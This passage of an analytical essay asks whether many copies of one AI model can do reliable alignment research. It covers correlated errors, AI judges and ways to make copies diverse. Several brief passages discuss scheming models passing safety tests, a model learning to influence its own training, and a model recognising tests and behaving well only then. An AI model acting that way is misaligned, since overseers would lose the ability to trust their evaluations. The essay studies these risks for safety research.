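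Suppose the laboratory starts with a 20% probability that the model is scheming, and that each paper reports a test that a model without hidden aims always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes lower the probability of scheming to about 0.02%.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass every test. Ten passes then leave a 2.5% probability of scheming, about a hundred times as high. Even a thousand more papers based on the same theory couldn't lower it below 2.4%. One more test that didn't depend on the theory would roughly halve it.

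Errors can be correlated because the agents are alike, because human reviewers have the same biases, or because the studies use the same methods and concepts. Some of these connections are easy to see, as when two papers use the same interpretability technique, but others are hidden. Connections can also appear suddenly. For example, if the next model learns to influence its own training, the conclusions of every paper that assumed it couldn't may become invalid at once.

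A laboratory could ask an agent to choose a few key papers for people to check closely. This would leave fewer connections to understand, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that the assessment would depend on the agent's choice.

### The effective number of judgements

A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much a group's agreement is worth. If *N* judges have errors of equal size, and every pair of errors has correlation *r*, then the effective number of independent judgements is

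N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each error has variance σ², the average of *N* independent errors has variance σ²/N. If each pair of errors has a positive correlation r, the variance is σ²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N, the same as for a smaller number of independent judges.

| Correlation *r* | Ten judges count as | A thousand judges count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
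| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

These values of *r* are illustrative, not measurements of alignment researchers. As *N* grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so adding judges soon makes almost no difference. The formula assumes all pairs of judges are equally correlated. When they aren't, people often use the average correlation as an approximation.

The result also depends on what counts as an error. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, studied 32 models on three sets of questions about whether one statement follows from or explains another. Together, the models counted as about two judges when each answer was scored as right or wrong. They counted as 2.3 to 3.8 judges when the measure was how well their combined answers matched the spread of human answers, and as 4.2 to 6.5 when it was how varied their departures from the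 human answers were.

The formula also describes averages and votes better than searches for flaws. If each review has an independent 1% chance of finding a particular flaw, at least one of a thousand reviews will almost certainly find it, although that finding would lose a vote. Many copies can therefore still be useful reviewers if someone can tell the few correct objections from the false alarms.

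### Errors within one model and between models

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) comes closest to measuring a workforce of copies. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked 15 open models 529 questions that call for rough numerical estimates, and collected about 2.5 million answers. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. At a correlation of 0.91, averaging the answers of thirty copies reduces error only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent answers.

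Averaging thirty answers from one model typically reduced the error by only 1.7%. Independent answers with no bias on any question would have reduced it by at least 74%. The random differences between copies cancelled out, but they were small compared with the error all the copies shared on a given question.

After three rounds of debate, the spread of answers within a team of copies had fallen by 93%, but their shared error had hardly changed. A laboratory that saw only the final answers might mistake this agreement for strong evidence. However, the models were small, and they were estimating quantities, not reviewing research. On another set of only 15 questions, the correlation within a model was lower, at 0.73.

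Most other studies compare different models, whose errors should usually be less alike than those of copies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, against 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, against 13%. These percentages aren't correlations, so they can't be used directly in the formula. Random choice is also a low baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models.

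Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more on wrong answers when they came from the same company or were more accurate. They also had models grade one another. A grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistakes.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more often two models agree than their accuracy alone would predict. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. In another test, nine models judged the written answers of 39 others, and all nine favoured models similar to themselves. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although their true scores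 on a multiple-choice version were 41% and 51%. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and didn't show that it causes the favouritism.

If this trend continues, a stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but checking whether other strong models agree with it would be less useful for finding the mistakes that remain.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven model families. On 1,000 questions about how two sentences are related, the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas Kohli would expect independent judges to be wrong on 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step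 raised the correlation to 0.46.

Correlated judges can still be worth combining. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, a panel of 21 model configurations was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but it did better than any single configuration.

### Reviewing longer work

Unlike these tests, research review requires finding the problem, not just choosing an answer. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by fresh sessions of the same model found 42.7% of the errors. Two such sessions had about half of their findings in common, so a second copy did help.

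One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than because it was a different model. Song also couldn't fully verify the records of the same-model reviews, so the exact figures need confirmation.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) separates these explanations better. Six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, and each accepted its own wrong answers more often than other models', even after adjusting for how readily each model's errors were accepted in general. If this carries over to research, copies of a model are especially poor at catching one another's mistakes.

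Reviews of scientific papers show a similar limit. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals, with help from 45 scientists. One AI reviewer raised 26.9% of the concerns that human reviewers had raised, and three together raised 46.3%. If the three had been independent, and every concern equally easy to find, they would have raised about 61%. Some of the shortfall could arise because some concerns are easier to find than others. About a quarter of the concerns the AI reviewers raised were ones that no human reviewer had raised.

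### Human researchers share mistakes too

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers share biases and that human research contains undetected errors. The case against copies therefore depends on how much more correlated the copies' errors are than those of humans. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from three companies to forecast the outcomes of 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

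The gap between the 0.77 correlation and the human figures may be smaller than it looks. Spiro calculates an error by subtracting the outcome (0 or 1) from the forecast, so two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Some of the 0.77 therefore reflects uncertainty about the events. The human figures also come from other research that may not be comparable.

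Kohli estimates that human panels count as 4.0 to 5.8 judges, roughly twice the figure for the nine models. But this estimate treats people's answers to a question as independent draws from one pool, and takes the majority's answer as correct. If most people share a bias, the method counts their biased answer as correct.

The models may have learned some of their biases from people. Spiro found that the models' average errors on five topics had a correlation of 0.87 with the errors human forecasters made before ChatGPT's release. With only five topics, the evidence is weak (p = 0.053), but it is a reason to doubt that human reviewers would catch everything the copies miss.

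Even if people's errors are less correlated than copies' errors, a large human field provides far fewer independent judgements than its size suggests. If the correlation is 0.3 for people and 0.9 for copies, a thousand people are equivalent to about three independent judges, and a thousand copies to about one. The additional judges are useful, especially when no experiment can settle the question, because disagreement may be the only warning that something is wrong. But nobody has measured either correlation for judgements about alignment research.

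### Correcting every copy at once

A mistake that all copies make is easier to study than a thousand different mistakes. A developer can give a model the same problem hundreds of times, find out when it fails, and change the instructions or retrain the model. Every new copy benefits immediately, and the laboratory can recheck old papers for the same flaw. Human researchers correct shared mistakes much more slowly. For example, they neglected the bacterial explanation for ulcers for decades.

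This advantage depends on someone discovering the flaw first. Fortuna and Bertalanič could use known answers to remove a model's average bias, but its errors on particular questions remained. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) simulated a system that repeatedly retrained on the mistakes its checker found. The error rate fell from 33% to 25% and then stopped falling, because the checker couldn't detect the remaining mistakes. With a perfect checker, the error rate fell to zero.

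The simulation is artificial, but a laboratory would face the same difficulty when judging whether a safety test will still work on a much more capable model. The laboratory can correct a known misunderstanding in every copy within a day, although a mistaken correction would spread just as widely. If all the copies and their human supervisors misunderstand the test in the same way, nobody will know to correct it.

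### Experiments and proofs

The copies' shared opinions matter much less when an experiment can test their ideas or a computer can check their proofs. In Anthropic's April trial, a bad training method got a low score even if all nine copies had thought it promising.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much a reliable check could add. When models failed a multiple-choice question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, though perhaps sometimes by luck. A group able to test each answer could use many of the correct answers that a vote discards.

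Automatic checkers can also make correlated errors. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined a program that marked one small model's answers to mathematical questions, with eight answers per question. The program's errors on answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53, so the eight answers counted as only 1.7 independent samples. The correlation was low when the program only had to tidy up formatting, but much higher for answers containing fractions, square roots or intervals. If copies write their answers in similar ways, a checker may repeatedly make the same error.

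Experiments and proofs also leave some of the most important judgements unchecked. A valid proof that a training method makes a model honest might use a definition of honesty that misses the kind of deception that matters. An experiment can show that a model behaved well in a test, but researchers still have to judge whether it would behave the same way with real power. If every copy used the revealing file name that Bowkis and colleagues describe in its tests, the model might recognise each test and behave well. If a thousand more copies repeated the experiment, they would get the same reassuring result.

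## Ways to make copies differ

Much of the evidence that copies are alike comes from sessions that all received the same instructions. But a laboratory can give each copy a different background, tell the copies to pursue different ideas, pick a varied set from their proposals, change which copies read one another's work, or add other models. Researchers have tried all of these, mostly on tasks much simpler than alignment research.

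Whether a remedy works depends on what counts as a difference. Suppose one copy proposes training a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect deception. A second copy proposes "a linear readout for spotting lies", which is the same idea in other words. A third proposes using a probe to detect sycophancy, which applies the same method to a new topic. A fourth proposes exposing deception by having two models cross-examine each other, which is a new method. Only the fourth copy has a different heuristic in Hong and Page's sense, the kind of difference a laboratory needs when its usual method has failed. Most studies of remedies measure differences in wording or topic.

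### A different background for each copy

Deng and colleagues propose that copies produce similar ideas because they all start from the same mixture of knowledge and then fixate on their early ideas. They tested a remedy for each cause. They asked 99 people and 99 GPT-4o sessions to come up with ten fitness products each. To compare the ideas by topic rather than wording, they sorted each one by its health goal, the psychological need it serves and the form of the product. These three attributes have 28 categories in total, which make 810 possible combinations.

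To counter the shared starting point, the model took on a persona. In some sessions it played a well-known fitness entrepreneur, and in others it played a random role from a public dataset, such as a veterinary technician who advises farmers. To counter fixation, a revision step had the model write ten short titles, then change them to be bolder and more distinct, and only then write out the ideas. Deng and colleagues repeated the experiment with two newer models. The table shows the number of different combinations that roughly 990 ideas covered. The 99 people covered 208 combinations.

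| Instructions | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 89 | 63 | 68 |
| Revision step only | 162 | 135 | 144 |
| Entrepreneur personas | 164 | 196 | 172 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 215 | 198 |
| Ordinary personas and revision step | 264 | 274 | 263 |

Personas make sessions differ from one another, and the revision step reduces fixation within a session. In random groups of ten GPT-4o sessions, the first ideas covered 8.7 categories on average without personas and 14.1 with ordinary ones, compared with 14.3 for people. But the personas increased fixation within each session. A session without a persona added about 1.02 new categories with each idea, almost exactly the human rate. An ordinary persona lowered this to 0.88, and the revision step raised it to 1.07.

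People gained nothing from the revision step. The 83 people who used it produced 184 combinations, compared with 196 from the 83 who didn't. Deng and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to drop a line of thought on request, while a model follows the instruction. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of revision, because the revision step also had the model produce all ten ideas at once instead of one at a time. When the model produced ideas one at a time, adding the revision step to personas helped less.

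Raising GPT-4o's temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of combinations it covered only from 89 to 97, and at 2.0 much of its output was too garbled to sort.

Newer models may produce less varied ideas by default. Without personas, ten first ideas from GPT-5.6 Sol covered only 4.2 categories, and the minimum is three even if all ten ideas are identical. However, Terwiesch and colleagues found more variety in newer models than in older ones, so the trend isn't settled. The default matters less if a laboratory never uses it, and ordinary personas raised GPT-5.6 Sol's figure to 13.1.

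Deng and colleagues didn't rate the ideas, so we don't know whether their quality fell. It is also unclear what a persona would do for research. They describe a persona as a cue that points the model to a different part of what it already knows, so a copy told to be a crystallographer learns no crystallography. It might still be more likely to think of crystallography when given a toxicology problem, the connection the outside solver made in the InnoCentive contest. Nobody seems to have tested this on problems where a method from another field is known to work.

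Terwiesch and colleagues had similar success with product ideas when they gave sessions random personas or design constraints. A constraint may suit research better than a persona. "Find a method that needs no labelled data" directly rules out the obvious approaches, while a session given the persona of a veterinary technician might still propose the same probe as every other session.

### Directions from a single plan

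A copy working alone can't see the other copies' answers, but it may be able to predict them. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, tested whether that is enough to make the copies differ. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for short stories, advertising slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects, and collected 150 answers to each of twelve prompts.

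The simplest remedy was to add a sentence to the prompt asking the model to make its answer stand out from others that might be generated for the same task. This raised the average distance between answers (one minus their cosine similarity) by 0.04 to 0.06 and used about 10% more tokens.

In the stronger remedy, one session first listed five broad directions for the task, and 30 of the 150 sessions then worked on each. Together with the extra sentence, this raised the average distance by 0.17 for GPT-5.4, 0.25 for Claude and 0.13 for Gemini. On average, a random sample of seven or eight of these answers was spread over the possible themes as evenly as all 150 ordinary answers.

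Ibrahim and colleagues also tried showing each session some earlier answers to avoid. With GPT-5.4, showing a session its own first answer and two others worked about as well as the plan, but it used 3.7 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, while the plan used 1.6 times as many. Showing every session the same three answers worked less well, as copies that all avoid the same examples can still give answers similar to each other's.

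These results partly answer the worry that a copy would choose directions that are too similar. A model that can't choose at random among ten options can still list all ten, so one plan can contain more variety than many separate choices. But the plan is still limited to the ideas the model produces, and in Anthropic's April trial, Claude's own research ideas were heavily skewed towards one method. Dividing 3,600 agents among five directions would also put 720 copies on each, and those copies would probably start to repeat one another again. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test larger numbers of directions.

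Quality didn't fall in these experiments, and the extra sentence alone raised the average score by between a quarter and two-fifths of a standard deviation. The scores came from automatic measures of creativity, and the one for slogans rewarded phrases that other slogans hadn't used, which is close to rewarding diversity itself. The gain remained when Ibrahim and colleagues left the slogans out. However, a strange use for a shoe counts as a success in this kind of test, but a strange training method also has to work. The distances also mix wording with topic and can't show whether two answers use different methods.

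### Choosing a varied set

Another approach lets the copies repeat themselves and removes the repetition afterwards. Xu and colleagues built a system called DivAlign that suggests one research direction to each member of a community, and tested it on the profiles of 95 AI researchers. For each researcher, Claude Haiku 4.5 summarised past work, tools and known gaps, proposed five directions, and scored each for how well it fitted that person. The system then filled the portfolio one direction at a time, always taking the candidate with the highest value of

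A − λρ

where A is the fit, from 0 to 1, and ρ is the candidate's similarity to the closest direction already chosen. The weight λ was 0.2. Suppose a candidate has a fit of 0.80 but a similarity of 0.9 to something in the portfolio, so it scores 0.80 − 0.18 = 0.62. A candidate with a fit of 0.75 and a similarity of 0.4 scores 0.67 and wins.

When each researcher received the best-fitting of the five directions, the average similarity between a direction and its nearest neighbour was 0.663. DivAlign lowered this to 0.608, while the average fit barely changed, from 0.774 to 0.773. Much of the repetition could therefore be avoided with almost no loss of fit, because the model had often generated another direction that was nearly as good and less common. Ignoring fit made the portfolio more varied but clearly worse suited to the researchers.

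More detailed background didn't reduce near-duplicates by itself. With one idea per researcher, the nearest-neighbour similarity was 0.704 when the model was given only a biography and paper titles, and 0.706 when it was given the full profile. A laboratory that gives each copy different papers to read may therefore still get many similar proposals, at least if the papers come from the same few subfields. When a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, proposed the directions, they fitted slightly better but were more alike. Their similarity before the selection step was 0.689 instead of 0.663, though selection removed most of that difference.

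Haiku also judged the fit of its own proposals, which is a weakness. Sixteen AI researchers compared DivAlign's sets of directions with those from the simpler method, and more often preferred DivAlign's for coverage, distinctness and quality. However, each set had five directions, and nobody carried out the research. The similarity measure has the same limits as Ibrahim and colleagues' distances. For example, it could give a low similarity score to two proposals that apply the same method, one to video and the other to medical scans.

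Selection also can't supply a needed idea if none of the 475 candidates contains it, whatever the value of λ.

### What happens when copies talk

Members of a research team usually talk to each other, and conversation can undo the variety that comes from starting separately. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss a topic and write one research proposal per group. Most groups used the model DeepSeek-V3. In every setting, the agents held 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics.

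They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many different ideas a set effectively contains. It serves the same purpose as 2 raised to the power of the idea entropy, but it is calculated from the similarity of the texts and needs no categories. When five doctoral students compared sets of proposals by eye, their judgments matched the score 87% of the time.

Leaderless groups of early-career researchers scored highest, at 8.1. Groups in which a senior expert led junior colleagues scored 6.9, groups of mixed seniority 6.1, and groups without roles 5.6. Groups of experts from different fields scored lowest, at 4.6. On neuroscience, the expert groups kept returning to combinations of multi-scale modelling, synaptic plasticity and clinical use.

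This looks like the opposite of what Deng and colleagues found, since both studies gave agents different personas. A possible explanation is that Deng and colleagues gave every session a different persona, whereas each group of experts contained a similar mix of fields. Groups with the same mix may well reach similar compromises, even if the members within each group differ.

Chen and colleagues attribute much of the convergence to authority. In about 61% of the discussions with a leader, agents opened their turns with phrases of agreement such as "building on", while fewer than 1% of these discussions contained a turn that opened with disagreement. Agents also stayed closer to the first message when it came from a leader. Their average similarity to it was 0.63, compared with 0.44 for the first speaker's message in leaderless groups.

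But the evidence about authority is mixed. Chen and colleagues describe the groups with a leader as collapsing, yet these groups had the second-highest Vendi score. In another test, where all agents spoke as equals, senior personas produced more variety than junior ones. The leaderless groups also wrote more than three times as many words per discussion, which might have given them more chances to move away from the opening idea.

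The more varied groups scored slightly lower on quality. On a ten-point scale, the leaderless juniors averaged 7.9 and the experts from different fields averaged 8.5, but the juniors' proposals were rated more workable. DeepSeek-V3 scored the proposals, most of which it had also generated.

Chen and colleagues also report that larger groups use their members less efficiently. The Vendi score divided by the number of agents fell from 1.03 with three agents to 0.47 with seven, which implies that the total score rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. But each group wrote a single proposal whatever its size, so there was no reason to expect seven agents to produce more than twice the variety of three. The result is a reason not to enlarge committees, but it has little bearing on whether more copies working separately would find more ideas.

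Two changes to the discussions helped. Ideas varied most at the start when every agent wrote down its own before reading anyone else's. Disagreement lasted longer when agents talked in small subgroups whose membership changed each round. A laboratory could easily do both and still let copies share results later. Sharing results seemed to help in Anthropic's trials.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure of the interaction causes the collapse more than any shortcoming in the model. Their results with GPT-5.1 don't fit this very well, because its proposals stayed in a narrow range under every persona and group structure they tried. They accept that a model's training may set a limit that structure can't overcome.

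### Mixing different models

If training limits diversity, the natural step is to use models with different training. Terwiesch and colleagues found that pooling product ideas from several companies' models increased diversity. The gain is probably smaller than one would expect from the number of companies, since models from different companies also tend to have similar ideas. Group structure still matters when a discussion mixes models. When Chen and colleagues combined DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the kinds of group that were more varied without mixing were still more varied.

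Mixing different models can also make results worse. In a "mixture of agents", several models answer a question and a model then combines their answers into one. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li et al., 2025) found that combining repeated samples from the single best model, a method it calls Self-MoA, often did better than combining answers from different models. A weaker model adds variety but also worse answers, which the combining model has to filter out.

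This is again a trade-off between diversity and ability, and which matters more depends largely on whether anyone can check the answers. Suppose each attempt by model A has a 0.6 probability of success on 90% of problems and a 0.01 probability on the rest. For model B, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.3. A team makes ten independent attempts at each problem.

| Team | One answer picked at random | Any correct answer recognised |
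|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts by A | 54% | 91% |
| Nine by A, one by B | 53% | 94% |
| Five by A, five by B | 47% | 98% |

Each attempt by B lowers the result when the team can't tell good answers from bad, but when it can, B's bad answers do almost no harm and the team benefits fully from B's rare strengths. A real combining model can recognise some good answers but not all, so its results fall between the two columns. The models that answered questions about Colombian law showed the same pattern, since their majority vote discarded many correct answers.

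So Self-MoA's success is good evidence about tasks where somebody must produce one answer and can't test it, but it doesn't show that copies are better at research in general. In a search with a reliable score, such as Anthropic's April trial, a laboratory could use its strongest model for most of the work and give a few places to other models. The best groups in Grim and colleagues' simulations had a similar mix, mostly experts with one or two random members. In the example, a single attempt by B achieves more than a third of the gain that five would.

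The example also assumes that B is good at something A is bad at. If B had the same 0.01 chance on the difficult problems, adding it would never help. This may often be true of two models that learned from much the same text, and the only way to find out is to compare them on problems the stronger one fails. In the one case where Kirgis and colleagues tried this on an open-ended research question, the second company's model failed too.

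### What no remedy has been shown to do

All these methods change what copies propose at the start, but none of the experiments followed the proposals through days of research. The variety of starting ideas disappeared during that stage of Anthropic's August trial. Convergence isn't inevitable, since assigned directions did last in April, but nobody has shown that copies given personas, plans or a varied portfolio would keep pursuing different ideas once a leaderboard showed one method winning.

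There is also no evidence that these remedies make copies' errors less correlated. A copy that plays a sceptic may raise more objections than usual, but it has the same weights as the copy it is criticising. If both believe that a flawed safety test is sound, the sceptic may raise many objections without questioning the test. A laboratory could check this fairly easily by planting errors in research reports, as Song did with code and tutorials, and counting how many more of them ten personas find than ten plain copies.

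The hardest approach to get from copies is one that no model learned about in training. A persona or a plan makes unlikely ideas more likely, but an idea may depend on a fact or concept missing from the training data. People are also limited by what they know, but some of their knowledge comes from failed experiments and unpublished hunches that are in no model's training data. Copies could acquire such knowledge by running experiments, which may be a better source of variety than any prompt.

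Researchers could test the limit by training a model only on text from before some approach was invented, then seeing whether any remedy leads its copies to propose that approach. The studies of remedies didn't try this. The closest evidence comes from product ideas, where Terwiesch and colleagues found that some parts of the human range remained hard for AI to reach even with 1,000 ideas. In one of their most successful remedies, people identified unmet needs and the AI proposed solutions. In alignment research, people could similarly look for failures that nobody has explained and give each one to a different group of copies.
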